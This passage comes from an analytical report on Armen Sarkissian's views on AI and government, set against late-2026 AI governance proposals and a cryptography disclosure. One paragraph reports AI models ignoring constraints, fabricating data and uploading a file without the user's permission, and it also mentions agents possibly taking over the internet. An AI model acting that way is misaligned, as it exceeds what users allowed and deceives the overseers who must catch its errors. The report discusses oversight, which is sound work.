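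One smaller part of ATOM did go ahead. STARMUS, a festival of science and music that he counted as one of its "satellites", came to Yerevan in September 2022, a year late and several months after he had resigned. Armenia's government has since backed a large AI data centre by the startup Firebird, but that project is separate from ATOM.

After his presidency, Sarkissian and his son Vartan refounded ATOM with a different purpose, as a non-profit organisation for health, well-being and longevity. They held its first conference in Singapore in 2023. Armenpress reported that Sarkissian had presented the original version to scientists from the National University of Singapore while in office. The university later became a partner.

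In November 2024, the new ATOM brought more than 350 people to the Science Museum in London for 16 panels, according to NUS Medicine's *ATOM Conference 2024* (2025). The conference led to four working groups, on gut health, the mind, women's health and how to measure the value of care. Sarkissian chaired a panel that covered AI, social media, faith, investment and climate. By November 2025, Vartan was ATOM's chief executive, according to the programme in NUS Medicine's *NIC Singapore Conference 2025, 13 to 15 November* (2025). Although a conference is much easier to deliver than a city, the revived ATOM has delivered more than the first.

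ATOM was a programme for attracting companies and training people, and neither version was designed to oversee technology. An overseer needs the power to demand information from companies, test their products and stop the dangerous ones. The first version might still have helped with oversight indirectly, because a country with its own AI researchers can staff a regulator able to check companies' claims. But a government may hesitate to fine IBM after spending years persuading it to open a laboratory.

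### From chess to drones

Sarkissian has been mostly optimistic about AI, but he gave one early warning about science and technology as a whole. In March 2019, at a conference on evolution and AI in Yerevan, he asked scientists to be "very cautious". He said everything from the hammer to nuclear energy can serve people but can also serve "the elimination of humanity", according to Armenpress' *Making Armenia pioneer in science and technology development*. He went on to recommend AI to every farmer.

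In 2020 he told readers of The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that there was "no tangible reason to be afraid of AI". The headline, *AI and humans will co-exist, not compete, and AI will serve us*, sums up his view. His main reason was that every earlier industrial revolution created far more jobs than it destroyed. That is a fair answer to worries about unemployment, although three revolutions are few to generalise from. It doesn't address whether people can control a system that acts on its own.

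At Germany's Ada Lovelace Festival in December 2021, Sarkissian compared AI's role in politics to its role in chess. He said that no one can become world chess champion today without training on a computer, and that AI could help players find the right moves in the future. The players would still be people, he said, because chess is also a contest of character, knowledge and culture. "The same will be in politics," he said. "People will make decisions, but artificial intelligence will help them." His office published the talk in *We must understand that we are entering a completely different era* (President of Armenia, 2021).

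Sarkissian uses chess as an example, but he proposes no rule for politics like those that keep people in control of chess. Computers have played better than any human for about twenty years, and people still contest the world championship only because officials enforce rules that bar computers from competing and players from using them during a game.

A chess engine also suggests a move and then waits, but an AI agent can carry out a task itself. In the Associated Press story *The king and AI*, Chan (2026) writes that in September 2026 OpenAI reported six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. They included disregarding normal constraints, fabricating data and uploading a file without asking the user. Chan also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI agents could take over the internet unless companies spend more time on safeguards.

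Sarkissian could answer that ministers already leave thousands of decisions to civil servants while remaining responsible for them, and that a person still chooses which tasks to give an AI agent. Delegation works as long as the minister finds out what happened in time to reverse it. Nobody can reliably call back a file once others have copied it, and an agent that fabricates data makes it harder to discover that anything went wrong.

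In the FOX 11 Los Angeles interview, he compares a million soldiers with a million AI-run drones. This fits the chess analogy even less well, because the advantage he describes grows as people make fewer of the decisions. If a person had to approve every drone's targets, a million drones in action at once would need about a million operators, and the country would need a mass army again. Having each person supervise ten drones would cut that to 100,000 operators, but they would have less time to judge each strike.

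Between 2020 and 2026, his examples moved from medicine and jobs to weapons. He has not withdrawn his claim that there is nothing tangible to fear, although a hostile army of AI-run drones would surely be a tangible threat. He does not discuss loss of control over AI in the 2020 article, the chess talk, the UCLA lecture or the FOX 11 interview.

Sarkissian attended King Charles's meeting with AI companies, where the subject came up. Chan writes that the king planned to tell the executives that people were "anxiously seeking your reassurance that we will not lose control of our destiny". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was a few years away. The meeting produced no commitments, according to Stan (2026) in *We will not lose control of our destiny*.

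### Can a government have a strategy without a plan?

Sarkissian told CFI.co in 2019 that governments should stop planning. Yet he told FOX 11 that Estonia, Singapore and the UAE owe their success partly to long-term vision. In the same interview he recalled that as prime minister in the 1990s he "had the plans of buying assets, oil and gas assets", according to Banks.am's *Armen Sarkissian* (2026). At UCLA he concluded "I think we have to plan our future" after complaining that countries had promoted electric cars without thinking about the used batteries.

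His criticism of Germany suggests how he might reconcile these views. Germany relied on cheap Russian gas, he said, when it could have spent "a couple of billion euros" on terminals for liquid gas from Qatar, the United States or anywhere else. Germany didn't have to predict the invasion of Ukraine to see the value of a second supplier. In 2022, it set aside up to €200 billion to protect households and companies from energy prices. If €2 billion of terminals would have saved a tenth of that, or €20 billion, they would have been worth building if the chance of losing Russian gas was more than one in ten.

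On this reading, governments should prepare for several possible futures instead of relying on a single forecast. That is good advice, and it answers most of the objection. But someone still has to estimate the odds, choose which dangers to guard against and find the money, and most people would call that planning. The battery problem, by contrast, needed an ordinary recycling plan, because anyone could foresee that car batteries would wear out.

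### Who judges the vision?

Sarkissian also believes that a leader's vision matters more than popularity. When a group of UCLA students interviewed him, he gave the example of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. One student, Kishore, objected that Lee restricted the media, arrested journalists and denied trials to critics. Sarkissian replied that Singapore is successful today because of Lee's vision. Kishore was not persuaded, and wrote that a good leader should also be able to win free, fair and regular elections and should protect people's liberties.

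At the lecture, another student asked whether it was worth sacrificing democracy for growth. Sarkissian said the two "are not connected to each other" and gave Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Luxembourg as examples of successful small democracies. He argued that institutions have to suit a country's history. He said Armenia's constitution was mostly the work of German consultants, and that it might succeed in Germany but fail in a country that had spent 70 years in the Soviet Union. He thinks that democratic values should develop gradually and that forcing them on a country fails, as it did in Afghanistan.

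His Nordic examples weaken the charge that he prefers autocrats. He could also distinguish popularity from accountability. Much of his complaint is about social media, where people "vote" on their leaders several times a day, but a prime minister can ignore Facebook for four years and still face the voters at the end. A government that never did anything unpopular would struggle to close a failing industry or build a gas terminal that might stand idle.

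But this defence relies on the elections that Kishore wanted to include in the test of a leader. Historians can judge Lee's vision now because they know how Singapore turned out, but Singaporeans in the 1960s couldn't know that, and other leaders of the period had grand visions that ruined their countries. Singapore held elections throughout Lee's time in power, but pressure on newspapers and opponents made it much harder for voters to hear the case against him.

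## How do his ideas compare with other plans for governing AI?

Sarkissian proposes general reforms of government and diplomacy, while most of the plans that governments, companies and scholars were discussing in late 2026 deal specifically with AI. This difference in purpose partly explains why those plans cover AI in more detail. A fair comparison should judge all the proposals by whether they provide what any institution needs, whether it handles AI or fishing quotas.

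Plans for governing AI can be compared by how concretely they answer six questions: who belongs, what the institution decides, whom its decisions bind, who pays, what triggers it to act, and by when it should be working. An answer is concrete if two strangers would apply it the same way. "Fifteen million people or fewer" is concrete because anyone can look up a population, but "successful" is not, because the two could disagree about whether Jordan qualifies. A plan can answer all six questions and still be a bad idea, and a new proposal may leave gaps on purpose.

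### What the UN has set up

Sarkissian's diagnosis is now close to the UN's official view. In June 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that the technology was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council in November that AI was reshaping societies faster than institutions could adapt, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

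The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, following a UN report from the previous year, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. The panel has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines, UN India reports. They review the evidence on AI's benefits and dangers so that governments can argue from the same facts, but they may not prescribe policy. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

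The Dialogue is the political half. Governments first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 UN members could attend. They did not intend to write a treaty, GDN Online reports. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica (2026). Their participation is directly relevant to Sarkissian's complaint that small states lack influence, though they had nothing to vote on.

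In a late November brief on helping countries build AI capacity, the panel recommended that they test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A small state can do this cheaply, because testing a chatbot in a creole depends more on fluent speakers than on supercomputers. A foreign laboratory is unlikely to do this testing first.

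Sarkissian could still argue that the UN moves too slowly for AI. It took about 22 months to go from its September 2024 report to the first meeting of the Dialogue, and AI companies released several generations of models in that time.

### A framework within a year

Guterres wants the next step to go faster. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments on 23 November 2026 to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He was speaking at an AI safety summit that the UN held with Barbados in Bridgetown. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Countries would also tell one another about serious incidents and near misses.

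The framework would have little legal force. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," said Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He said countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. Independent overseers can be useful without legal powers by publishing what they find, but they need access to the models, which a company or its home government could refuse.

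Guterres made a similar point in September. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated and nobody could verify them. His own framework would face the same objection unless evaluators could check what companies reported. He leaves office at the end of December, so most of the year he set will fall under his successor.

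The politics around the summit fit Sarkissian's thesis rather well. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, said she should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and that this had to be a condition of sale. Norway and Finland, with fewer than six million people each, started a separate "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it.

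Small states can evidently lead on AI, as these three did without a permanent club, but they lack bargaining power. A company that disliked Mottley's condition could give up the Barbadian market with little loss. The nine foreign countries Sarkissian treats as models have about 60 million people in total, roughly as many as Italy, so a company would find it harder to give them all up at once. Setting joint terms of purchase would give the S20 a specific task, although Sarkissian has not proposed this.

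### A regulator paid for by the industry

The most detailed plan came from a company. Hassabis's July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body for the most capable models. The body would publish benchmarks, and a laboratory whose model scored above the threshold would count as a "Frontier Lab". These laboratories would at first submit their models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception.

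Once the tests had been shown to work, any frontier model, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body might update its tests every quarter, which is one answer to Sarkissian's complaint about institutions that keep to an old timetable. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

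Hassabis took the idea for an AI standards body from FINRA, a non-profit that regulates American brokers. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* that the firms pay for FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise self-regulators in this way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release.

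Neither man got the government he wanted. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But a draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, according to American reporting summarised by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

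Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies had then decided to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set rules for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers are still undecided. 李 writes that the planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself and did not expect Meta to be in the first round. By early December there was no public sign of a launch.

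American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can expel a firm that breaks its rules. Expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public. The companies' version keeps the industry funding but removes that threat, so a laboratory that dislikes a standard could leave.

Small states have no role in either version. They would still benefit, because a company that fixes a dangerous flaw before releasing a model in the United States usually fixes it for customers in Botswana too. But American agencies would help choose the tests, and those agencies have little reason to check whether a model gives safe medical advice in Setswana.

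### A treaty and a pledge

Mauritz Kop, who founded Stanford's Center for Responsible Quantum Technology, proposes a UN treaty on quantum technology and an enforcement agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* (2025). The agency would apply safeguards to quantum and AI technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Kop uses "quantum" to refer to actual devices such as quantum computers and sensors. He also sketches a "quantum-relativistic" theory of innovation, which he calls a philosophical thought experiment, a label that would also suit quantum politics.

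The atomic approach has already been tried under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check it, and the agency's board can report a violator to the Security Council. This works partly because uranium is scarce and hard to enrich in secret. Anyone who obtains an AI model can copy it onto a few drives, so inspectors would probably have to watch data centres and chips instead.

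The treaty may also trouble small states. It recognised five nuclear powers and required other members to forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. A similar treaty for AI could lock in the lead of the United States and China. Kop wants countries to share the benefits and risks fairly, and he calls for the two powers to cooperate again. Unlike the S20, his agency depends on that cooperation.

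The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is much less demanding. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, The Next Web reported that month. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signers. Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, allAfrica reports. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles to enter a market. The pledge would have some force if governments with large markets required this.

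### The plans side by side

| Plan | Who belongs? | What does it decide? | Whom does it bind? | Who pays? | What triggers action? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S20 | About 20 "successful" small states | Joint initiatives; arbitration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Soon" (2020) |
| More science in government | Any government | How ministers use evidence | Nobody | Not stated | Not stated | No date |
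| UN panel and Dialogue | 40 experts; 193 states | What the evidence shows; no binding rules | Nobody | Mainly the UN | Regular reports and meetings | Working since 2026 |
| Guterres's framework | UN members | Common safety measures and tests | Nobody, unless states write it into law | Open | Open | November 2027 |
| Hassabis's standards body | Labs above a benchmark threshold | Whether a model passes | Volunteers, then all frontier models in the US market | Mostly industry | A planned release | He hoped for the end of 2026 |
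| Companies' Standards Authority | Three founders; the rest undecided | Rules for tests, incident reports and auditors | Unclear | Not announced | A release or an incident | Early 2027 |
| Kop's agency | States that join a treaty | Safeguards on quantum technology and AI | Treaty members | Member states, if it copies the IAEA | A suspected breach, if it copies the IAEA | He asks for "serious examination" |
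| Paris Call | 18 leaders of governments, 11 of AI organisations | Principles for testing and alerts | Signers, by promise only | Signers, presumably | A serious incident | Signed; no deadlines |

The column showing whom each plan binds is the most discouraging. The UN panel, the Dialogue and the Paris Call already exist, but none of them binds anyone. Hassabis's mandatory stage and Kop's treaty would be binding but are still only proposals, so the S20's blank in this column is less unusual than it looks. Its blank on membership is harder to excuse, because Hassabis also had to choose an elite and did so with a published threshold that his board would revise. Sarkissian could set a similar threshold, for example a minimum score on a named index.

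His call for more science in government does badly on the test for a different reason. It is advice, which a minister could follow tomorrow without needing members or a launch date. The test is better at showing that, at present, nobody could tell if a government had failed to follow it.

### An example from cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid.

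The comparison below is this report's analysis of what each plan would have let a small state learn or do. Sarkissian has not made these claims for his proposals.

It helps to know first what the state would gain from an earlier warning. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this danger. If data must stay secret for *x* years, and replacing the old cryptography takes *y* years, then the data is at risk when

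*x* + *y* > *z*

where *z* is the number of years until somebody can break the old system. Health records that must stay private for 20 years, in a country that needs five years to replace its systems, are at risk if the break comes within 25. A warning one month earlier takes a month off that total, while a better technical staff might take off two years. Speed matters more for bank payments and digital signatures, where an attacker could do damage on the first day.

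Sarkissian's advice on science therefore looks stronger here than in the table. Anyone can read the joint statement and the new standards, but a ministry without its own cryptographers might not understand that they concern it. A ministry that has cryptographers could start listing which systems rely on older methods, beginning with those that protect the longest-lived secrets. According to World Bank figures quoted by Global Issues, high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents, while low-income countries have six.

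The S20 would help less, though with fewer members it would be less likely than the UN to leak a secret. If each government that learns a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* governments is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 18 per cent for twenty governments and 86 per cent for all 193 in the UN. The 1 per cent is invented, but the example shows why a company might agree to brief the S20 and refuse to brief the General Assembly. The S20's members would still have to trust one another. Any spy agency could exploit a weakness in encryption, so Israel and Qatar, for example, might not want each other to learn of one.

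The UN panel could explain the discovery to every government, but only using public information. Small states could complain at the Dialogue in 2027. Mottley's kill switch would not help, because the weakness is in the mathematics and exists whether or not Barbados buys the model.

The Paris Call looks more promising, because both companies had signed it less than four weeks earlier and it provides for alerts about serious incidents. But this probably was not a serious incident, because no model had escaped and nobody had suffered an attack. Guterres's framework would have the same problem if it covered only incidents and near misses. Hassabis's body would test models for this sort of ability before release, and might have delayed one until the most exposed systems were safe. It would have shared the details with American agencies, but they already had them.

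In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention under the IAEA that requires a government to notify other countries at once if a nuclear accident may affect them. Kop's agency could administer a similar duty for AI. The rule would also have to cover discoveries and apply to companies, since in this case the companies knew first.
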